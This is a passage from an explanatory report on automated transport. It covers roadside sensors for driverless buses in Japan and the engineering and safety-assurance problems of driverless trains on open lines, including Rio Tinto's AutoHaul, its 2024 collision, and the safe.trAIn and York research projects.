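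Two other towns had trouble with their equipment. In Shimotsuke, a camera's mounting sank a few millimetres, which moved part of the scene out of view. Staff noticed before the trial and fixed it in about six hours. In Shijonawate, a roadside lidar detected oncoming vehicles correctly, but a programming mistake made the system report that the bus could go. The person on board had to take over several times, and the repair took 19 days.

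The Shijonawate system was not fail-safe in the way a railway track circuit is. Designers can make the bus wait when a message is missing, but a false "clear" is much harder to guard against because the bus relies on the sensor for what it can't see itself. The message becomes part of the safety case, and somebody has to inspect the equipment as carefully as a railway inspects its signals. The ministry found that local authorities had little experience of this and that nobody had clearly divided the work between them and the bus operators.

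An attacker who took over a roadside unit could send a false "clear", perhaps at many junctions at once. A digital signature lets a vehicle check which unit sent a message, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls that unit. Vehicles can also be attacked. In Land Line's *Tennessee plans to develop smart freight corridor*, an association of American truck drivers objects that a proposed federal law on automated vehicles wouldn't require companies to disclose intrusions or take vehicles off the road after one.

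Supporters of roadside systems can answer that drivers already depend on traffic lights, which also fail, and that vehicles can fall back on their own sensors when the roadside data stop. This fallback is safer, but the vehicle must carry everything it needs to operate without help. The roadside equipment can still make merges and turns smoother, but it no longer reduces the intelligence the vehicle needs.

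## Driverless trains on open railway lines

An ordinary railway line is a fairly clean test of how much harder an open environment makes driverless operation. As on a driverless metro, the train runs on rails and signalling keeps it away from other trains, but people, cattle and lorries can get onto the track.

Filip (2022) notes in *Synergies between road and rail transport* that a car driver may go ahead unless something forbids it, whereas a train may move only with a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. This rule also applies on open lines, but a movement authority rules out only other trains, so a tree may still lie across the track.

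According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), driverless metros contain no machine learning and engineers can certify them from end to end, but they need a controlled environment, new infrastructure and new trains. On an open line, the train has to detect obstacles, and some projects must manage this without changing the infrastructure. The software then has to do the driver's existing job, including dealing with bad weather and unplanned events.

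The comparison between metros and main lines is imperfect because they differ in more than fencing. Erskine and Milburn (2019) point out in *Digital Train Control* that main lines also have complicated junctions, differing speeds and many kinds of train, while a metro usually runs identical trains on a simple route.

### What the driver was handling

The British train driver's manual is 948 pages long. Erskine and Milburn list the duties that matter most for driverless running, and conventional equipment can take over many of them.

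| What returns on an open line | Conventional remedy | What remains for learned perception |
|---|---|---|
| Lineside signals | Movement authorities sent to the train by radio | Reading the lights, if the railway keeps them |
| Level crossings | A bridge, or barriers and fixed sensors | Crossings without such equipment |
| Trespassers and animals | Fences | Whatever gets past them, and unfenced stretches |
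| Fallen trees, rocks and floods | Detectors at known trouble spots, lower speeds in storms | Obstructions anywhere else |
| Track workers | Electronic protection that keeps trains out of their section | Anyone working outside it |
| Faults on the train | Trackside detectors for hot bearings and dragging parts | Odd noises and movements that nobody listed |

Most of the remaining task is detecting obstacles away from the places that engineers have equipped. Detection helps only if it comes early enough for the train to brake.

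### Seeing far enough

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) and slowing at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,400 metres to stop (44.4² / 1.4). A two-second delay in braking adds 89 metres. The table shows how wide a person half a metre across would appear at the braking distance in an image 2,048 pixels wide.

| Speed | Braking distance | Person's width with a 60-degree lens | With a 6-degree telephoto lens |
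|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 10 pixels | 111 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 353 m | 2.5 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 1.1 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m | 0.6 pixels | 7 pixels |

A telephoto lens helps on straight track in clear air. On a curve, trees or a cutting may block the view. If the curve has a radius R and the obstruction stands a distance m inside the track, a camera on the centreline can see along the track for about

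√(8Rm).

On a curve with a radius of 1,500 metres, trees 5 metres from the centreline on the inside limit the view along the track to 245 metres. A train would have to slow to about 67 km/h to stop within this distance, however good its sensors were.

In a small test reported in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), Josh H, John McD and colleagues at the University of York photographed green signals from 400 metres and tried to find them with a detector based on OSDaR23, a public set of railway images. It produced no valid detections. The researchers weren't surprised, since many of the images in OSDaR23 have low resolution and the set focuses mainly on obstacles and track. The test therefore doesn't show from how far away a purpose-built detector could detect obstacles, but 400 metres is less than a third of the detection distance needed at 160 km/h.

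Train drivers need to see a signal only a few seconds before they reach it. The York researchers give a requirement of 4 to 8 seconds, or 220 to 440 metres at 125 miles an hour (about 200 km/h). This is enough because an earlier signal warns the driver to start braking for one that shows stop, but no signal warns the driver of a cow on the line.

Human drivers usually can't stop in time for an obstacle on the track either. At 1,400 metres, the eye can only just distinguish details about 40 centimetres apart, so a person on the track is barely more than a speck. If a driver recognizes the person at 400 metres and brakes at once from 160 km/h, the train still reaches the person at 135 km/h, less than a second later than it would have without braking. Hughes (2022), an engineer at the mining company Rio Tinto, calls drivers' attempts to intervene "rarely successful" in the presentation *The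 use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*.

The train driver can at least sound the horn, which in this example gives the person about nine seconds' warning. The horn is less effective at warning lorry drivers. A review by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, found at least 25 level-crossing accidents in which the horn failed to alert the driver of a heavy vehicle.

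On fast lines, then, a detector that only matched a driver's eyesight would prevent few collisions. A sensor at the crossing itself can prevent many more. In August 2025, a passenger train in Brisbane, carrying a driver and about 300 passengers, hit a truck that had been stuck on a crossing for almost five minutes, according to ATSB's *Truck became stuck on level crossing prior to passenger train collision* (2026). At 100 km/h, a train covers more than 8 kilometres in five minutes. A fixed sensor connected to the signals would have had plenty of time to stop the train, and would only have needed to detect that the crossing was occupied.

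### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Rio Tinto runs driverless trains on open track in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Its AutoHaul system received safety accreditation in May 2018, and the first driverless ore train ran that July. The budget had passed $1 billion by then, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*.

Chris Jackson's November 2019 article in Railway Gazette International describes a network with 1,700 kilometres of track connecting 16 mines to four ports. By February 2019, 51 of its 57 trains ran unattended. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, describes a typical train as 2.5 kilometres long and weighing 28,000 tonnes. Hughes gives a loaded weight of about 37,000 tonnes and a stopping distance of more than 700 metres.

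The trains receive their movement authorities by radio, so they don't have to detect lineside signals. In 2022 the network had 57 level crossings with active warnings, 47 of them on the driverless part. Yusuf and colleagues, from the system's supplier, counted 42 two years earlier. Flashing lights, barriers, cameras and laser scanners protect these crossings.

1. The scanners check whether anything is standing on the crossing.
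2. If something stays there too long, the system shortens the movement authority of any approaching train so that it ends before the crossing.
3. The train's protection equipment brakes it to a stop.
4. Once the crossing is clear, the train receives a new movement authority.

None of this requires learned perception, because the scanners, like the platform sensors in Nuremberg, monitor a fixed piece of ground. They still have trouble with dust, low sun, vegetation, wildlife and reflections from the crossing's barriers.

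Hughes reports that one train stopped about 55 metres short of a crossing where a truck had stayed too long, and that another braked automatically after someone drove round the barriers. He doesn't count either as a "true success" because he thinks nobody had yet really needed the system. The system can't help if a vehicle enters the crossing just ahead of the train. At 80 km/h, a train covers 700 metres in about 32 seconds, so a car that enters the crossing with less time than that before the train arrives depends on its own driver.

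Away from the crossings, the train has no equivalent protection. If each scanned zone is 20 metres long, all 47 together cover less than a kilometre of the network. Elsewhere, a detector on the locomotive registers an impact, and a controller in Perth, more than 1,500 kilometres away, reviews the recorded video before deciding whether the train may continue. This addresses one of Hughes's worries, that nobody would know if a train hit something in such a remote place, but it does not prevent the collision.

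In 2022 Rio Tinto was planning to add cameras with AI that could recognize people and vehicles near a crossing, even in dust. By then AutoHaul had run more than 30 million kilometres without a driver. Conventional sensors were enough for driverless operation on this open line, provided the company and the regulator accepted the remaining risk of collisions. Erskine and Milburn write that AutoHaul hasn't resolved all the problems of watching an open track, but that its safety case satisfied the regulator.

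Rio Tinto also kept people for the difficult parts of the job. Drivers still take trains through ports and yards, and response teams along the line deal with breakdowns. Small red and green lights on each locomotive show ground staff whether it is safe to board. Western Australia's regulator recommended similar indicators after two haul trucks drove off while operators were about to climb in.

According to Jackson's interview with a Rio Tinto adviser, the biggest safety gain was that drivers no longer have to travel long distances by car to change shifts in remote places. This benefit doesn't depend on how well the trains detect obstacles.

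### The collision of May 2024

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, about 80 kilometres from Karratha, a driverless train ran into the stationary, broken-down ore train it was on its way to recover. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*.

One train hit another, which is the accident signalling is meant to prevent. No animal or road vehicle was involved. Recovering a train is awkward under any block system because the rescuing train has to enter an occupied section, so staff need a special procedure to let it in.

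The Mining and Energy Union says six crew members were at the disabled train when the other hit it, but Rio Tinto said nobody was nearby. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports the union's claims that controllers had sent an "on-site override" command to the wrong train and that workers got away after a mayday call. Rio Tinto suspended the procedure but said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe.

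AMSJ's *Mining giant’s safety systems ‘catastrophically failed’ says industry* reports the union's claim that the company had introduced the override after an earlier collision on the network, at Marandoo. If so, a measure added after one collision contributed to the next. The national rail safety regulator was still investigating in July 2024, so the union's explanation remains an allegation.

### Does remoteness work like a fence?

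Few people live near the line, so few cross it. VTT, a Finnish research institute, cites AutoHaul as an example of a purpose-built or isolated rail network. Rio Tinto also owns the mines and the trains, and can close minor crossings to the public. According to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, there are 61 of these crossings, which serve farms and maintenance crews.

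Remoteness reduces the number of encounters but doesn't block them as a fence does. In September 2024, a truck driver failed to stop at a crossing about 48 kilometres south of Alice Springs and collided with The Ghan, a passenger train with 260 people aboard. The ATSB's *Truck did not stop at level crossing before The Ghan collision* (2026) records serious injuries to the truck driver. Drivers who have used a crossing for years without meeting a train may even become less careful.

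It is hard to tell from the record how much Rio Tinto's scanners add. Hughes reports 244 level-crossing collisions in Australia over five years, and ATSB's *Review of level crossing collisions involving trains and heavy road vehicles* puts the number of crossings in use at almost 11,000. An average crossing therefore has a collision about once in 225 years, and 47 average crossings would have one about every five years. Even if AutoHaul's crossings had no collisions in their first four years, that would be weak evidence that the scanners help, because 47 average crossings would have a 43 per cent chance of having none either.

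Remoteness probably matters more between crossings, where no scanners protect the trains. A similar train on a suburban line would meet trespassers far more often. It would also carry passengers, who might be hurt in a derailment and would need help after a breakdown. Rio Tinto avoids both problems because its ore trains have nobody on board. Its safety case can't simply be reused for a regional passenger line.

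### The regional train in safe.trAIn

The German project safe.trAIn aimed to construct a safety argument for a driverless regional passenger train with learned obstacle detection. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues at Siemens (2023) describe this aim in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, and call safety assurance for such trains on unrestricted lines "still unsolved in general".

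Railway engineers usually test software thoroughly before release and then change it only every few months or years, because each change needs a new assessment. Zeller and colleagues expect a learned detector to need much more frequent updates, since its training data can't include every unusual case. Their process is meant to speed up the assessment without weakening it.

1. Engineers state the conditions in which the train will run, and carry out a hazard analysis.
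2. They check the training data for gaps and wrong labels, then train the detector and test it alone.
3. They test it with the rest of the train's software in simulation, and then on the real computers with physical sensors.
4. On the track, the detector first runs in "shadow mode", in which it watches but doesn't control the train. Only later may it operate the brakes.
5. Independent assessors examine the safety case, which links each claim to evidence from these tests.
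6. In service, the train looks for situations unlike its training data, goes into a safe state if it meets one, and sends the data back for the next version.

This is a plan for collecting evidence, and the 2023 paper doesn't report that any detector had completed it. Several steps were still unsolved, including turning a description of the operating conditions into a suitable set of test scenarios. The last step also assumes that the software detects new situations, which Waymo's cars often failed to do at roadworks.

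Shadow running on a quiet railway produces evidence slowly. Suppose a real obstacle turns up once in 50,000 kilometres, and the railway wants 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000. The detector would have to encounter about 3,000 obstacles without a miss, which would take about 150 million kilometres. Fifty trains that each run 200,000 kilometres a year would need 15 years to cover that distance, and the developers would retrain the detector many times before then. They can put dummies on a test track instead, but they have to show that dummies are as hard to detect as real obstacles.

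False alarms are also a problem. If the detector examines 20 images a second and raises one false alarm per million images, it stops the train about once every 14 hours.

Such a stop is less dangerous than sudden braking on a motorway, because the signalling holds back the train behind. Erskine and Milburn therefore propose a design in which AI may only slow or stop the train, while conventional protection continues to enforce the movement authority. A detector error then can't send the train into an occupied section. In a driverless car, learned perception also helps determine where the car may go, so its mistakes can cause more kinds of harm.

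A missed obstacle remains dangerous under this design. Erskine and Milburn note that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, advised against AI for all but the lowest of its four safety levels. In 2019 the French and German national railways nevertheless hoped to run driverless trains on open lines within about six years. Filip reports that highly automated suburban trains went into service in Hamburg in 2021, but with drivers on board. In 2025 the York researchers still described moving from closed metros to open main lines as difficult, largely because of perception and assurance.

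### One route at a time

The York researchers think a railway is regular enough to analyse route by route. Curves, signals, stations and crossings stay where they are, and a driver has to learn each route before working on it. An automated train could likewise be safe on the routes that engineers had studied, without having to cope with every railway.

They therefore prefer an operational domain model to the operational design domain that car developers use. An operational domain model lists the hazards that any train on a particular line is likely to meet, whereas an operational design domain starts from what the system can handle. If cattle stray onto the line every summer, the model includes them whether or not the train's cameras can detect them. This suits a railway because a train can't go round a difficult kilometre of its route, while a robotaxi company can refuse a trip through a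 difficult district.

In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) build the model into a seven-step method called SACRED. Engineers describe the planned service and its surroundings, look for hazards, check them with drivers and against accident reports, and rank them. They then plan for failures, compare what the train must do with what existing technology can do, and write down the limits for safe operation. The motivating example is a hypothetical driverless version of Berlin's S-Bahn, and the paper does not test the method on a real train.

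The 2025 study tested one part on a simulated route into Newcastle, where the software had to predict the next use of power or brakes. It compared a simple statistical model, which treated all its information as equally important, with a second model that gave more weight to whatever mattered at that point of the journey. During steady running, the simple model was right 65 to 75 per cent of the time and the second about 80 per cent, or about 90 per cent when also given the previous control inputs. A railway professional who knew the route had set the weights, so the result shows the value of local knowledge on one line. The study did not test whether the software could detect its surroundings.

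Route knowledge is most useful for things that don't move. Engineers can work out the sighting distance at every point of a line and decide where to add a fence, a fixed sensor or a lower speed limit. But the researchers exempt weather, lighting and "incidental obstacles" from the claim that a route stays the same, and obstacles are what the train most needs to detect. With a map showing where the empty rails should be, the software can pick out a strange object more easily, but someone still has to show that it will do so reliably.

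For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight railway professionals, mostly current or former drivers. They used the interviews to question three assumptions: that automation developed for cars will work on trains, that railways are ready for it, and that the industry knows how to measure safety. All the participants thought driving a train was fundamentally different from driving a car. Two explained that a train driver has to know about signals, crossings and station speeds kilometres in advance, while a car driver mostly reacts to them on arrival.

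The eight drivers welcomed equipment that would help them read signs and signals, but had little desire to see drivers removed. The researchers found them through the British train drivers' union, ASLEF, which has an obvious interest in the question, and eight people can't represent a whole industry. Their descriptions of the work are still useful because they mention hazards that a camera on the train would hardly help with. One driver asked how often anyone checks a 120-year-old embankment. He was referring to the derailment at Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran onto debris from the slope beside the line. The researchers thought it impractical to detect the debris early there. They added that the slope had a drainage system for debris, but its design didn't meet the code.

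The same participant objected to treating a stopped train as automatically safe. If a railway closes a line, some passengers will drive instead, and he thought the industry should count that risk as well.
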